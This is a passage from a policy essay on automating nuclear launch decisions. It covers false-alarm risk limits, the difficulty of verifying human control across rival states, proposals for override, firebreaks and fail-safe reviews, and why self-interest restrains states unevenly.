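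The risk depends heavily on what triggers the system. Suppose early-warning sensors produce a serious false alarm once every ten years. A machine that launched on their warning alone would have to reject at least 199 in every 200 of those alarms to stay within the limit. Perimeter could have rejected such alarms much more easily, because sunlight on clouds doesn't shake the ground or cut off communications with Moscow. The system in the Estonian scenario is the dangerous kind, because it would respond to early-warning sensors. It would also be switched on during a war, with real aircraft nearby.

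A rival's decision to automate doesn't raise the limit. The rival's false launches would be a danger whatever the first state did, and a second unreliable machine would add to it. The limit might even fall, because the rival's system could answer a false launch before any person could hesitate. If one state's decision leads the other to copy it, the two machines' combined risk of a false launch has to stay below 0.05%, or 0.025% each if they are equally reliable. That calculation is generous to the first state because it ignores any deterrent benefit the rival gains.

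### How would a rival know that a person decides?

Two states that both understood this could agree to keep people in charge, but each would want to know that the other was keeping its word. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer weighs a warning or just approves whatever the system recommends. Technicians could also reconnect an automatic launch program after inspectors left. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's weapons.

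They also haven't agreed on what they would be verifying. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* found no agreed definition of human control in their pledges to maintain it, and no active talks among the major powers about applying the principle. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, points out that one government may mean that a person must approve a launch, while another may mean that a person can stop it.

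Several proposals from 2026 try to make human control more concrete. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, from April, lists four properties that a system should have: people can reject its output without disrupting their work, they can trace what produced it, uncertain or serious cases go to higher officials, and the output cannot trigger an attack directly. The paper sensibly treats these as matters of engineering, but an inspector would find some much easier to confirm than others. For example, it is easier to check that no cable connects a computer to a launch circuit, which is a physical fact, than to check whether an officer feels free to reject the computer's advice.

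*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) would instead score a system on how well the state can understand, predict and override it, whether the state has time to intervene, and how well it can audit the system's decisions afterwards. The ability to override counts for 30%, more than any other factor, though the paper acknowledges that it found no published research that sets such weights. A plain weighted average could also hide a fatal weakness, because a system that nobody could override could still score 70% if it did perfectly on everything else. A rival would probably trust a minimum mark for each factor more than an average, but would still have to take the state's word for most of the marks.

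Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block any move towards nuclear use without human approval. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI would not choose nuclear targets. Governments would regularly tell a standing group of experts how they use AI in nuclear command. Physical separation is the most promising part, since inspectors could in principle check for it. But a state that showed a rival exactly how its launch orders travel would also show it where to attack. And separation wouldn't stop a person from acting on a bad warning. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that ruling out launches by AI does little to prevent unintended launches.

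The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests starting with smaller, voluntary steps. States could tell one another their principles for human control, give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and set up channels for discussing AI incidents. The model is the Vienna Document, under which European countries, the United States and Canada exchange military information and announce large exercises. These steps would not prove that a person decides whether to launch, but they could prevent a war by letting one state tell another that a drone had malfunctioned.

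The history of nuclear verification is somewhat encouraging. Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that inspection under past agreements ranged from highly intrusive visits to remote monitoring. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to verification have been political, and recommend doing the technical work now so that it is ready if politics improve. They may be too optimistic if they expect the same pattern with AI, because a change to launch software may leave no trace outside the building, while a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away.

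### Holding back alone

Because a treaty would be hard to verify, some specialists look for limits that a state would want even without one. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends that states limit their own use of AI and judge its risks as part of their whole nuclear posture. A state with hidden submarines and a policy of waiting before it responds can be far more cautious about AI than one that would lose all its missiles within an hour in an attack.

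The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use, for example through internal "fail-safe" reviews. It stresses that states can take these steps without negotiation, a treaty or verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposes that the next reviews cover AI as well. If a review finds a way for software to send a false launch order, fixing that fault protects the country even if its rival never looks for the same one. Commanders would probably be fairly willing to fix it, because, as Torges argues, such safeguards protect their own control.

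This argument is strong for launching nuclear weapons, where the worst mistake could destroy the state that makes it. It is weaker for targeting in an ordinary war. An army that checks its targets carefully acts more slowly, while much of the benefit goes to civilians on the other side. The army also benefits, since strikes on the wrong building waste missiles and alienate allies, but a commander who is losing may not care. Targeting needs laws of war because self-interest won't always be enough to make armies careful.

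Self-interest is also a weak restraint on a nuclear state that fears losing its leader and its missiles in the first hour of a war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. The law doesn't make clear whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, which gives Kim Jong Un a reason to make sure retaliation doesn't depend on his survival. Dropping that plan might do more to keep North Korea's nuclear launches under human control than any inspection could, but South Korea would give up part of what it relies on to deter him.
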